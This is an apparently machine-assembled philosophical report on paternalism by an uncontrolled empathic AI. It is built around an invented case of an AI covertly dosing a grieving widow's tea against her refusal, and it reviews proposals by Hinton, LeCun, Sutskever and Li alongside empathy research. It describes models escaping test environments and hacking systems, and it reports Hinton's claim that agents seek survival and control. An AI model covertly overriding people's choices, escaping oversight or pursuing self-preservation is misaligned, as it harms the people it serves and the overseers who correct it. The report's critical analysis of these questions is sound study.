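# Empathy-driven paternalism by autonomous AI

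## The question and the terms it needs

Empathy-driven paternalism is interference with a person's choice, for that person's own good, by an agent that acts because of how the person feels. Parents, doctors and friends all practise it at times. This report concerns paternalism by an artificial intelligence that no human can reliably correct or stop, and that helps people because their suffering causes it something like suffering of its own. Such a system would be kind in one familiar sense, but it might not leave people alone when they ask, because people often choose things that make them feel worse, such as sitting up night after night with a dying relative or keeping a promise they have come to regret.

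This discussion uses one invented case throughout. A woman's husband has died, and she is in deep grief. A harmless treatment would end the grief and leave her memories intact. She understands what it does and is of sound mind, but she refuses it because she regards the grief as part of having loved him. The AI that looks after her house estimates how she feels from her voice, face and sleep, and its own internal state worsens when hers does. It could put the treatment in her tea. The question is whether it would, and whether giving it some form of respect for her decision would stop it.

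The case isolates a conflict between how she feels and what she has decided. The treatment is harmless, so she has no medical reason to refuse it. She is competent, so nobody can say that she does not know what she wants, and her refusal harms no one else.

### Empathy and concern

Affective empathy means feeling something like what another person is feeling because they feel it. For example, a friend's throat tightens when he hears the widow crying. When applied to an AI, the term covers any internal signal that rises and falls with someone's estimated feelings and drives what the system does, whether or not the system is conscious.

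Cognitive empathy means working out what another person thinks, feels or wants, which someone can do without being moved. A fraudster who preys on the newly bereaved is good at it. Empathic concern means caring about another person's good for their sake. Affective empathy often prompts this concern, but a tired hospice nurse who no longer feels a pang may care about patients as much as anyone else on the ward.

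The widow's AI may have excellent cognitive empathy. It may predict that she will refuse and be able to explain her reasons as well as she can. That knowledge does not by itself change what the AI does, because a signal that tracks how she feels drives its actions, and she feels terrible. Empathic concern is harder to apply to the case, because caring about her good does not settle what her good is.

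### What her good might be

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare (how well a life goes for the person living it) into three families, a division Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

On the experience account, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it. "Felt welfare" below means how good or bad a person's experience is to them, now or summed over time. If the widow's good consists only of felt welfare, she is making a mistake and the tea would correct it. The standard objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) a machine that gives its user any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many people say they would not plug in, and they take this to show that they care about more than how things feel.

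On the preference account, a life goes well when the person gets what they want, whether or not it pleases them. The widow wants to go on grieving, so the treatment would make her worse off even if she woke up cheerful. But it is unclear which wants should count, since she may be glad of the treatment once the grief has gone. An AI that consulted her preferences a week later could report that she approved. The treatment would have produced that approval, however, so it is poor evidence that she was wrong to refuse.

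On the objective account, some things are good for a person whatever they feel or want. The usual lists include knowledge, friendship and achievement. This account could support either side, since one person might hold that mourning a husband belongs to a good marriage, and another that a woman who cannot enjoy her grandchildren is missing a good she ought to have. Some lists also include running one's own life, and on those lists the tea deprives her of something good even when everything else improves.

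Affective empathy tracks feelings, so it fits the experience account of welfare most closely. An AI with a strong empathic drive would therefore tend to act as though that account were true, whatever its designers believed about welfare.

### Agency, autonomy and paternalism

Agency is the capacity to form aims, choose for reasons and act on the choice. Autonomy is a person's authority to decide matters of their own life. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known statement of it in *On Liberty* (1859): "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." An act can violate a person's autonomy without reducing their agency. After the tea, the widow can form and pursue aims as well as before, and perhaps better, since grief weakens the will. Her agency may be intact even though her authority over her own mind was disregarded.

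In his entry on paternalism in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing something, or by leaving it undone, when:

1. the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does so without Y's consent;
3. X does so only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

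The dosed tea meets the first condition because the definition includes the word "autonomy". The widow can still do as she likes the next morning, so a definition that mentioned only liberty might not cover her case. The condition about motive is harder to apply. An AI that dosed her only to quiet its own signal would not be acting for her benefit, so it would fall outside Dworkin's definition. She would still lose her grief, so this discussion covers both motives.

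Soft paternalism permits interference only when the choice is uninformed, unfree or incompetent. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. Hard paternalism permits holding him back, at least sometimes, even when he knows the bridge is unsafe and means to cross anyway. The widow knows the relevant facts, so dosing her is hard paternalism unless someone can show that grief has damaged her capacity to choose.

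An override can also be open or covert. The tea is a covert override. Orderlies who hold a patient down override her openly, and she can protest, sue or at least resent them.

This difference helps to separate respect for the widow's agency from a wish to spare her upset. An AI that respects her agency treats her stated choice (what she says or shows she has decided) as a reason to let it stand, regardless of how being overruled would make her feel. An AI might instead leave her alone only because overruling her would upset her. As long as every override is open, an observer could hardly tell the two motives apart. But if the AI could treat her without her noticing, the wish to spare her upset would no longer give it a reason to hold back.

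### Why the absence of control matters

Most human paternalists work under some supervision. A doctor who slips a sedative to a patient who has refused it answers to colleagues, a licensing board and the courts. An AI under human control is in a similar position. Suppose a clinic runs the widow's system and her daughter finds out about the tea. The clinic can switch the system off and the developer can retrain it, so the next mourner can keep her grief if she wants to. Even if the system has a crude idea of what is good for people, it may do limited harm because people can overrule it.

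An uncontrolled AI acts on its own motives, and no human can reliably correct or stop it. The widow's refusal therefore counts only as far as those motives make it count. If the system misjudges what is good for her, the error persists, and if copies of the system look after many households, they repeat the error wherever someone is in mourning. Covert overrides are worse because nobody finds out that there is anything to complain about.

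Researchers disagree about whether such systems will exist. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026), a CNN report from August, recounts disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems, and a similar disclosure by Meta. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, told CNN that he expects systems to become more able to escape control as they get smarter, though he also said that "we're still in control". Care for people played no visible part in these incidents. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", called the models amoral and said they were only trying to complete their goals. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026), published the same week, describes a panel on which Andrew Ng, a former head of Google Brain, disputed the story that AI is becoming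 a separate species that could take over the world. The question about the widow is conditional because the incidents show that containment can fail, but not that people will permanently lose the power to correct these systems.

### Proposals to rely on an AI's care

Hinton has done the most to make the question practical. He spoke on 12 August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reported his view that companies will fail to keep AI "submissive" because systems much smarter than people will find ways around any restraint. Hinton wants developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI instead. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, gave more of his reasoning. Hinton argued that any capable AI agent will soon develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more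 control, and that the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby with its mother. He conceded that he did not know how to build such instincts technically.

He has kept to the idea since. At a conference in Toronto he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, and one of his slides had the AI wanting humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reported a fuller version he gave at the Starmus festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026. Hinton said that a baby's cry can determine what its mother does because instinct pushes her to respond. He said designers should make an AI that would not want to remove this drive even if it could rewrite its own code, just as a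 mother who longs to sleep through the crying would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) noted that researchers have no reliable way to produce such a disposition.

Hinton's worry is extinction, and a mother is a more reassuring model for that problem than for the widow's case. A mother learns from crying how her baby feels, and the baby "controls" her through its distress. It has no considered decisions for her to respect, and a good mother routinely overrides what it reaches for. The widow's decision conflicts with what would relieve her distress, and an AI that responded to her as a mother responds to crying would act on the distress. Hinton also noted, in Egan's 2025 report, that social pressure as well as instinct leads mothers to care for their babies. An uncontrolled AI would have the instinct without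 neighbours or a family court to restrain it. Hinton wants the drive to be permanent, but an AI that would never wish to lose it would also never wish to correct it. His slide mentions people's potential alongside their happiness, which leaves some room for a person's own aims, but it does not settle which should prevail when the two conflict.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on LinkedIn within days that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own "objective-driven AI". In that design, a system can act only to complete objectives people give it, subject to guardrails (midian182, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are*). The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* listed subservience to humans and empathy among the guardrails, along with many low-level ones such as not running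 people over. Both outlets presented the two men as broadly in agreement, but the difference that matters most to the widow is that LeCun pairs empathy with submission, while Hinton turned to care because he expects submission to fail. Under LeCun's design, her refusal could stop the tea, provided that the system submits to her and not to a worried son who has told it to cheer her up. If submission fails, the AI is still empathic but nobody controls it. That prospect does not seem to alarm LeCun, whose outlook Forlini (2026) reported on in October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

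Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, would extend the care beyond humans. In an interview published on 25 November 2025 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies should aim for an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". Sutskever thinks this may be easier than making an AI care about humans alone, because the AI will be sentient too, and because he believes empathy arises when a mind models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so the criterion might do little to keep humans in control. Sutskever granted that it might not be the best criterion.

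He also raised a difficulty much closer to the widow's. He said that if a sufficiently powerful system cared for sentient life in a very single-minded way, "we might not like the results". He wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems but was not sure how to impose one, and he wondered whether the answer was to avoid building an ordinary reward-pursuing agent at all. He observed that people tire of one reward and move on to another. He also did not think obedience would solve everything. He imagined an AI that earns a person's money, argues their political case and sends them a short report, while the person says "keep it up" and is "no longer a participant". Such an AI would carry out every choice the person stated, but the person's agency would weaken from lack of use.

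The most direct reply to Hinton came from Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who heads the company World Labs. Speaking at Ai4 the day after Hinton, she called his idea "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency", Egan reported. Her call to preserve agency supports respecting the widow's refusal, but her call to preserve dignity may not. She also said that no human should be asked to let go of their dignity or "should choose to" do so. If dignity limits what people may choose, a machine that protected it could override them too. It might, for instance, refuse the treatment to a widow who wanted it, on the ground that mourning is the dignified course.

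Li also rejects the situation Hinton is planning for, in which nobody controls AI. Zhao (2025), who interviewed her in December 2025, summarised her view as that AI is and will remain a tool and that humans must stay in control of it. Li called AI a tool again when she appeared with Hinton at Ai4 in August 2026. Someone who uses a tool can also stop using it, so in Li's view the widow is safe as long as the person controlling the AI takes her side.

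## What affective empathy registers and what it misses

### From a cue to concern or distress

Affective empathy starts with a cue. When a widow's voice cracks on the telephone, the friend who hears it feels his own chest tighten. This matching state needs very little understanding. Zaki (2016) describes babies who, in their first week of life, become distressed at another infant's cries but not at a recording of their own, well before they show any sign of working out what other people think.

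David Hume gave an early account of how an observer comes to share another person's feeling, which he called "sympathy" because the word "empathy" didn't enter English until the twentieth century. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics*, Hume thought the observer first forms an idea of the other person's feeling, as he would of any other fact. Imagination then turns that idea into a fainter feeling of the same kind, so someone who sees anger feels a trace of it. Hume distinguished sympathy, in which the observer knows the feeling belongs to someone else, from contagion, in which a person in a crowd catches a mood without thinking about whose it is.

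Observers who feel another person's suffering can respond to it in different ways. The encyclopedia's example is the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite see a beaten traveller and cross the road. On one reading, they feel his suffering, find it overwhelming and get away from it. The Samaritan feels it too, but it turns into concern for the traveller, and he stops to help. Psychologists call the priest and Levite's reaction personal distress. Someone in that state wants relief for himself, and he can get it by helping, by leaving or by shutting out the sight or sound of the suffering.

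If the AI's signal works like personal distress, the AI has the same choices. It could treat the widow or stop listening to her. A designer who wanted it to help would therefore tie the signal to the AI's best estimate of how she feels, whether or not it is listening, so that ignoring her brings no relief. But this change is worse for the widow in one way, because it removes the only response that would have left her alone.

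Concern for another person depends on a belief about how that person is faring. In *These Things Called Empathy*, the social psychologist C. Daniel Batson describes empathic concern as a response "congruent with the perceived welfare of someone in need". The perception can be wrong. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, point out that, on many accounts, a man who believes his friend is sad, feels for him and tries to cheer him up has shown real empathic concern, even if the friend was not sad.

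### What the signal leaves out

In affective empathy, the observer's matching state reflects whether the other person's feeling is good or bad and how strong it is. In people, it often also reflects the kind of feeling, such as grief or fear. It does not reflect the other person's reasons, commitments or plans, or whether they have consented to anything.

Suppose the AI's signal *s* depends only on *f*, its estimate of how the widow feels, and rises whenever *f* rises. A second widow grieves exactly as much but has asked for the treatment. Since *f* starts at the same value for both women, a treatment that would raise *f* equally in both would also raise *s* equally. An AI that picks whatever raises *s* the most will dose them both, because its calculation doesn't include consent.

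An AI that tracks feelings can take a refusal into account indirectly, by counting the first widow's anger at being overruled, but a covert dose would avoid that anger.

Feelings are also about things. Her grief is for a particular man, and an observer who understood why she holds on to it would be closer to her own point of view. But that understanding comes from cognitive empathy. The philosopher Michael Slote holds that fully developed empathy already includes respect, but the mechanism described here can't support that larger claim.

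The strength of the matched feeling can also mislead. Hume noticed that people feel less for those who are far away or unrelated to them, though he thought their moral judgments should not weaken in the same way. An AI that looks after one house might feel a great deal for the woman in it and little for anyone else.

The table lists five cases in which a person's feelings conflict with their choice. Cognitive empathy alone does not determine what the agent should do, so its column lists what the agent would know.

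| Case | An agent moved by affective empathy would | An agent with cognitive empathy would know | An agent that wants people to get what they prefer would |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marathon runner in pain near the end | Want her to stop | That she has trained for months and means to finish | Hand her water and let her run |
| The widow who refuses treatment | Want to end the grief | That she regards it as part of having loved him | Leave the grief alone |
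| A man fasting for his faith | Want him to eat | That he has made a vow and accepts the hunger | Keep food out of his way |
| A contented addict | Leave him be, or keep the supply steady | That he feels fine, and whether he wishes he could stop | Need to decide which of his wants counts |
| A person who refuses the experience machine | Want to plug them in | That they want a life that is real | Leave them outside it |

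The runner is the weakest case against affective empathy. Her pain will last another hour and her pride may last for years, so an agent that added up her felt welfare over time would probably let her finish. Only an agent that considered just her present feelings would pull her off the road. The case is stronger if she hates running, expects to come last and entered because she promised her dying brother she would. An agent that added up her felt welfare might then stop her, although her reason for going on is as good as before.

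An agent that adds up feelings over a longer period can still fail the man who is fasting. Suppose his fast permits water, and the agent secretly dissolves some sugar in it. He feels less hungry all day, and at sunset he is as satisfied as ever because he believes he has kept his vow. Measured by his feelings alone, this is the best available outcome, but he wanted to fast, and the agent has broken his fast without his knowledge.

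The addict's case involves the opposite error. He has a steady supply and feels fine, so nothing in his face or voice troubles an empathic observer. Treatment would make him miserable for weeks, so an agent moved by his feelings might help him avoid a clinic he has booked himself into. Affective empathy does not always lead an agent to interfere, and sometimes it leads the agent to stand by when the person has asked for help.

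The addict is also a hard case for an agent that follows preferences, because he may both want the drug and want to stop wanting it. Harry Frankfurt used such an addict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) to show that people have desires about their own desires. If the addict has booked the clinic, the agent has a stated choice to guide it. If he has only said at times that he wishes he were different, it is much less clear what fulfilling his preferences would involve.

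Nozick's experience machine is the extreme case of this conflict, because a user who has plugged in no longer knows they are floating in a tank. Nozick gave three reasons for not plugging in. People want to do certain things, as well as have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They may also want contact with a reality deeper than one that people have made. An agent that tracked only feelings could not give these reasons any weight, because the user would never feel that anything was missing.

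People's reluctance to plug into the machine is disputed evidence about welfare. Felipe De Brigard, in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), asked people to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and to choose whether to leave. Many chose to stay, which suggests that some of the reluctance to plug in comes from attachment to the life one already has. This weakens the machine as an argument against the experience account of welfare, but the AI still cannot tell from a person's feelings whether they would accept the machine or refuse it.

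### Caring about what people want

Another account of kindness would avoid most of these results. Kaj Sotala (2023) proposes in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* that a caring person simulates someone else, predicts what they would want, and finds it intrinsically rewarding when they get it. A man who prefers chocolate ice cream is glad for his friend to have vanilla. Someone for whom monogamy is sacred can want a non-monogamous friend to keep living as suits them. Sotala did not care for the ball-jointed dolls a friend of his collected, but he liked to think of her having them, and he would have wanted to know if she had lost interest. An agent built this way would leave the widow's tea alone, because she does not want the treatment.

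Sotala thinks that people already use most of the abilities that caring requires in ordinary life. Two people carrying a table across a room can pick their ends without speaking because each has a rough idea of what the other would agree to. Even a servant who hates his master has to model the master's wishes. Caring, on this view, adds only that the person values the other getting what they want. An AI that follows instructions well needs much of the same modelling, so Sotala suggests that a kind AI might be "reasonably easy" to build.

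A commenter on the post replied that the added component is the hard part. The commenter wrote that a capable AI will also have a clear concept of not killing everyone, but this does not mean that anybody knows how to make the AI value it. The commenter also asked a question that applies to the widow's treatment: how would such an AI distinguish brainwashing from an unpleasant experience that a person is later glad of, given that the person approves afterwards in both cases?

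Another commenter suggested having a language model tell a story and ask every character, after each event, whether they want to undo it. This check would fail too, because the widow would approve of the treatment after receiving it. An AI that simulates what she wants therefore has to decide whether to use her wishes from before or after the treatment.

Sotala concedes that people sometimes override a young child or a mentally ill person because they assume the person will later be grateful, and he thinks many of these judgments depend on culture. He also accepts that people often mispredict what others want, and that a caring person may still wish to override a preference they find really upsetting. A widow who will not stop grieving could well be upsetting to live with.

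A more basic doubt is that Sotala's examples fit both accounts. The friend who enjoys her dolls, the friend who enjoys vanilla, and the happy non-monogamous friend each want something that makes them feel good, so an observer who merely shared their feelings would behave in the same way. Sotala even describes his pleasure in the dolls as coming from the prediction that his friend will enjoy them. Only cases like the fast can distinguish the two accounts.

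A researcher could vary a stranger's expected feelings and the stranger's decision independently. Suppose a volunteer can secretly sweeten a hungry stranger's water. If the volunteer's wish to do so depends on how hungry the stranger looks and doesn't change when he learns that the stranger has vowed to fast, he is acting from affective empathy. If the wish disappears when he learns of the vow, he cares about what the stranger wants. The act must be secret because otherwise he might hold back out of good manners or fear of a scene. With an AI, the researcher could also check whether the internal signal changes when only the stated choice does.

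Suppose the widow's husband had asked a friend before he died to burn his letters unread. He no longer has feelings to share, so if the friend burns the letters for his sake, affective empathy cannot be the whole explanation. Many people do keep promises to the dead, though a sense of duty might explain that as well as care does. People may have both affective empathy and care for what the other person wants, and experiments on whether empathy leads people to override others bear on which one guides them when the two conflict.

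### Imagining oneself and imagining the other

Observers often have to imagine either how another person feels or how they themselves would feel in that person's situation. Batson, Early and Salvarani (1997), in *Perspective-Taking*, had undergraduates listen to a fake interview with a young woman in serious need, which they were told was a radio pilot. A third of the students were instructed to stay objective, a third to imagine how the woman felt, and a third to imagine how they would feel in her situation. Both groups told to imagine feelings reported empathy, in the sense of concern for her, but those who imagined themselves in her place also reported personal distress.

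Batson and colleagues took this to suggest a difference in motive, since other research had linked empathy to a wish to help the other person and personal distress to a wish to relieve one's own distress. They inferred the motives from the emotions that the experiment found.

People who imagine themselves in someone else's situation also bring their own preferences to it. Suppose the widow's son asks himself how he would feel if his wife died. He would hate the grief and want it to stop, and he has no particular views about mourning, so he concludes that his mother needs the treatment. He has sincerely tried to put himself in her place, but he has judged it by his own preferences. His sister asks how their mother feels, and starts from what she knows of her, including the evenings she chooses to spend with the photographs.

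An AI could make a similar mistake, even though it has no marriage to imagine losing. When it doesn't know what the widow wants, it might assume she wants what most mourners in its training data wanted.

The daughter's method is better but also limited. If she imagines only how her mother feels, she learns about the pain but not the refusal, which she knows about because her mother told her.

### Guessing and asking

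Most people expect that imagining another person's point of view will help them understand that person. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), described several of their tests to 336 online workers, and about 68 per cent predicted that people told to take the other person's perspective would do better. The researchers then ran 25 experiments and found no consistent improvement.

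The first fifteen experiments used standard tests with strangers, such as naming the emotion in a photograph of a face, telling real smiles from fake ones and spotting lies. The researchers told one group to take the other person's perspective and gave a control group no such instruction. Across all fifteen, the perspective takers were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Few of the individual results were statistically significant, and in one smile test the perspective takers did better. In one experiment, people told to consult their own feelings became significantly worse at reading faces. In another, telling people to empathise with the person in the picture did not help. The researchers put little weight on these extra conditions, but the results don't support the idea that a stronger empathic response helps people read someone's emotions.

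In nine further experiments, people predicted the tastes and opinions of a partner or of someone they had just met. Perspective taking again did not help, and on one of three measures it made the predictions somewhat worse.

The last experiment compared imagining with asking. It involved 104 heterosexual couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would respond, on a seven-point scale, to 20 statements of opinion, such as whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. The control group used whatever method they liked. A second group spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. Other groups spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. Their partners answered aloud, so they still had to turn the answers into ratings on the scale.

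On average, the control group got 4.9 of the 20 answers exactly right, the group that imagined got just under 4, and the group that asked about everything got 8.6. The typical error was 1.46 points for the control group, 1.71 for those who imagined and 0.88 for those who asked. Imagining was significantly worse than the control only on the second measure, so the firmer finding is that asking helped and imagining did not. People who asked about only half of the statements improved on that half and not on the rest, though the researchers had chosen largely unrelated statements.

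Across the groups, people believed they had got nearly 14 answers right when they had got about 6, and those who had asked were not reliably more confident than those who had guessed. If an AI judged its own accuracy as poorly, its confidence that it understood the widow would be poor evidence that it did.

Eyal and colleagues' findings also complicate the criticism of the son for projecting. Perspective taking often made people less self-centred, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. Telling people to assume that the other person shared their views exactly did not make their predictions significantly worse. An earlier study found that married people would have predicted their partners' views more accurately by assuming complete agreement, since spouses tend to think alike. Projection does harm when two people differ on the point in question, as the son and his mother do about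 grief.

These experiments concerned opinions, films and faces, not medical decisions. The control groups were already trying to guess what someone thought, so the results do not show that thinking about other people is useless. The last experiment had only about twenty couples in each group. A system with years of recordings might also predict the widow better than a spouse could.

But the AI in her house does not need to predict her decision, because she has told it. Her answer supplies what the empathic signal left out. Whether that answer protects her depends on why the AI asked. If it asked only to forecast her feelings more accurately, it would have no further use for her refusal once it was confident that the treatment would make her feel better.

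## Whether empathy leads people to override others

A direct test would need someone who has made a decision, an observer whose empathy the researcher can raise or lower, and a way for the observer to overrule that decision for the person's own good. The experiments below each have only some of these elements. Most deal with compassion rather than shared feeling, and in most of them nobody has refused anything. But they put people in situations where sparing someone pain, or doing them good, conflicts with honesty, fairness or what that person asked for.

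### Compassion and kind lies

A comforting lie covertly overrides someone's decision, though mildly. A student who is falsely told that her essay is fine will probably not rewrite it, although that decision was hers and she needed the truth to make it well.

Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017), in *Lying Because We Care*, tested whether compassion makes people tell more of these lies. They defined compassion as an emotion that moves a person to relieve someone else's suffering, and distinguished it from feeling what the other person feels. In this report's terms, they studied empathic concern.

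In their first experiment, 396 American undergraduates read a poor essay by a student applying to a graduate programme and rated it in private. They then read a message supposedly from the same student. For half of them it described the death of a cousin who had been the writer's best friend in childhood, and for the other half an ordinary trip to buy groceries. They then rated the essay again, knowing that the writer would see this rating. The researchers told all the participants that the feedback would help the writer improve the essay before entering it for a small prize.

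On a 100-point scale, the participants who had read about the death raised their ratings by an average of 5.4 points the second time, and the others by 2.1. The difference was statistically significant but modest, at a little over a third of a standard deviation. The compassion group's final average was only slightly higher, at 30.3 against 29.1, because that group had happened to start about two points lower.

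The researchers also asked participants how much they had cared about preventing hurt feelings, being honest and helping the writer improve. Reading about the death increased only their concern about hurt feelings, which statistically explained part of the extra inflation. Participants' own distress did not explain it, which counts against the idea that they were soothing themselves.

Some participants may not have been lying, since learning that the writer was grieving might have made them think better of her work. They did rate the bereaved writer as warmer and more competent, but the effect remained when the researchers adjusted for these impressions. However, the researchers did not ask participants whether they considered their own feedback dishonest.

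A second experiment, with 139 online workers, measured how compassionate people generally were instead of trying to make them more compassionate. More compassionate workers tended to inflate their feedback more (a weak correlation of 0.18), even though they also said they cared more about being honest and helping the writer improve.

In the third experiment, 432 undergraduates saw either pictures and a short film of suffering people or neutral material. They then judged 200 times which side of a square contained more dots. Answering "right" paid ten times as much as answering "left", whether or not it was correct. Some participants earned the money for themselves and others for a charity that supplies mosquito nets. When the left side clearly had more dots, participants earning for the charity gave the false answer 63.6 per cent of the time if they had seen the suffering and 57.7 per cent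 if they had not. Compassion made no significant difference when participants kept the money, so it did not make people more dishonest in general. But the people who benefited were not the people being deceived, so the result is only weak evidence about whether compassion leads people to deceive someone for her own good.

The essay experiments are closer to the widow's case, but the writer had not said whether she wanted kindness or candour, so the participants did not go against her stated choice. They would have been overriding her if she had asked for a frank opinion and they had given her a flattering one.

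### Gifts and favours

Donors can also put what they think is good for someone ahead of what that person wants. Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007), in *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, let participants donate to a diabetes patient who smoked. The patient was willing to pay for nicotine patches, but less than the market price.

That detail makes it possible to separate two kinds of generosity. Suppose a box of patches costs $30 and the patient would pay only $10 for it. Spending $30 on patches gives the patient something they value at $10, whereas $30 in cash would buy things they value more. A donor who cared only about what the patient wanted would therefore give cash.

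Jacobsson and colleagues found that average donations were 40 per cent higher among participants who could give nicotine patches than among those who could give money. When participants could give both, more than 90 per cent of the donations were in patches. The pattern held when the researchers changed the wording, used food stamps instead of money and used exercise instead of patches.

The donors took nothing away from the patient, who did not have to use the patches, so the gift barely meets Dworkin's condition that a paternalist interferes with liberty or autonomy. The researchers also varied what people could give, not how much they felt for the patient. The donors' preference for patches over cash does not seem to be a response to the patient's feelings, since giving up cigarettes is unpleasant and a donor who wanted to cheer the patient up might well have sent cash. People can be paternalistic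 because they have a view about what is good for someone, with or without affective empathy.

Smoking is also a special case, because donors may have doubted that an addicted person chooses freely, or may have been thinking of the people who breathe the smoke. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism*, note that real paternalistic policies usually raise concerns about effects on other people, which makes it hard to isolate the paternalist's motive. They also think it reasonable to assume that paternalistic judgments are open to bias, as people's choices for themselves are.

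Empathy can also lead people to break a rule for someone's benefit. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, Batson and colleagues (1995) ran two experiments in which participants made an allocation decision that affected other people's welfare. Participants led to feel empathy for one of those people were more likely to favour them unfairly. In one experiment, participants could move a sick child called Sheri Summers into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of others who were waiting.

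This result concerns fairness rather than autonomy, since Sheri had not refused help and the people wronged were the others in the queue. It is relevant because empathy sometimes led people to act against a moral principle. Respecting a competent person's refusal of help is also a moral principle, but Batson and colleagues did not test whether people feeling empathy would be less likely to violate it.

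### Empathic helpers who hold back

People who feel empathy for someone in distress don't necessarily choose the quickest way to end it. In *Empathy and Helping*, Sibicky and colleagues (1995) had 84 participants encounter a person who was visibly distressed over an anagram task and who asked them for hints. They told some participants to observe the situation and others to imagine how the person felt. They also told half the participants that too many hints could harm the person in the long term.

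This warning made no difference to the number of hints the observers gave, but participants who imagined the person's feelings gave fewer hints after hearing it. The British Psychological Society's *The psychology of altruism* cites the experiment to support the view that altruists will not help when helping would harm the other person's welfare.

This seems to conflict with the essay experiments, in which compassionate people inflated their feedback although they knew that accurate feedback would be useful. But Sibicky and colleagues told participants that helping could do harm, while the essay raters heard only that feedback could do some good. Lupoli and colleagues allow that compassion might make people more honest if the later benefits of honesty were large enough. The anagram experiment was also small, with about 21 people in each of its four groups, and its participants did not have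 to foresee the harm themselves.

The experiment is good evidence that empathy does not always make people short-sighted, but it is not evidence that empathy makes them respect what others decide. The person had asked for hints, and the empathic participants gave her fewer because they had come to believe that hints were bad for her. Their motive was paternalistic, since they put her longer-term good ahead of her request. It is debatable whether withholding the hints was itself paternalism, because nobody has a right to hints and withholding them may not interfere with her liberty.

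This kind of foresight would not protect the widow. Her treatment is harmless, so a helper who looked ahead would find no later damage to weigh against the relief.

### Suffering and apparent incompetence

People might also overrule someone who is suffering because suffering makes that person seem less capable of running their own life. Gray and Wegner (2009) proposed in *Moral Typecasting* that people tend to sort others into moral agents, who do good or evil, and moral patients, who have good or evil done to them, and that the more someone seems like one, the less they seem like the other.

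In one of their experiments, 78 people recruited on and around a university campus read about two men, Michael and Jeffrey, who were alike except that Michael was genetically more sensitive to pain. The men stole a car together. Participants rated who was more responsible on a scale from 1 (definitely Michael) to 7 (definitely Jeffrey), where 4 meant they could not decide. The average answer was 4.41, so they leaned slightly towards blaming Jeffrey, who was less sensitive to pain.

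In another experiment, 101 people read that Jeffrey hid cocaine in Michael's desk to get him fired, because the two were competing for a promotion. They then read that each man had separately short-changed a waitress. They blamed Michael a little less than Jeffrey, with an average of 3.76 on a similar scale. Michael's earlier misfortune had no bearing on what he did to the waitress, though the difference in blame may simply reflect participants' dislike of Jeffrey by then.

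Gray and Wegner found a related effect on how people see a sufferer's companion. Participants read about a science teacher who shared a train compartment with either a frightened orphan or a decorated Red Cross pilot. Terrorists boarded the train, and the passengers eventually overthrew them. Participants considered the teacher more responsible for the revolt, and thought he could withstand more torture, when his companion was the orphan. The widow's son, comparing himself with his weeping mother, may similarly see himself as the one who acts and her as the one who needs something done for her.

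These experiments measured responsibility and blame, not competence to choose. A jury may go easier on a defendant who has had a hard life without thinking that someone else should manage his money. The idea that people see someone who is suffering as unable to decide therefore extends Gray and Wegner's findings.

The findings themselves are open to question. *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect*, by Qinyu Xiao, set out a plan to repeat the studies with larger samples. In a poster for the project, Xiao called the original studies underpowered and criticised their reliance on single questions. Many Labs 2 (2018), a large replication project, repeated one of Gray and Wegner's comparisons and found a slightly larger effect than the original. But that comparison was between an adult who harms a baby and a baby who harms an adult, and people would hold the adult more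 responsible even without typecasting.

The theory has also drawn objections. *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (2012) argues that morality involves much more than one person doing something to another. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* describes six studies in which people saw wrongdoers as having less agency, although typecasting predicts that they should seem to have more. These results do little to challenge the other half of the theory, about sufferers, which is the half that applies to the widow.

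### Need and capacity

*Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself* (Schroeder, Waytz and Epley, 2017) measured beliefs about mental capacity more directly. The researchers compared aid that limits recipients' choices, such as food, with aid that lets them choose, such as cash. They predicted that people would prefer restrictive aid for recipients who seemed less able to think, plan and control themselves.

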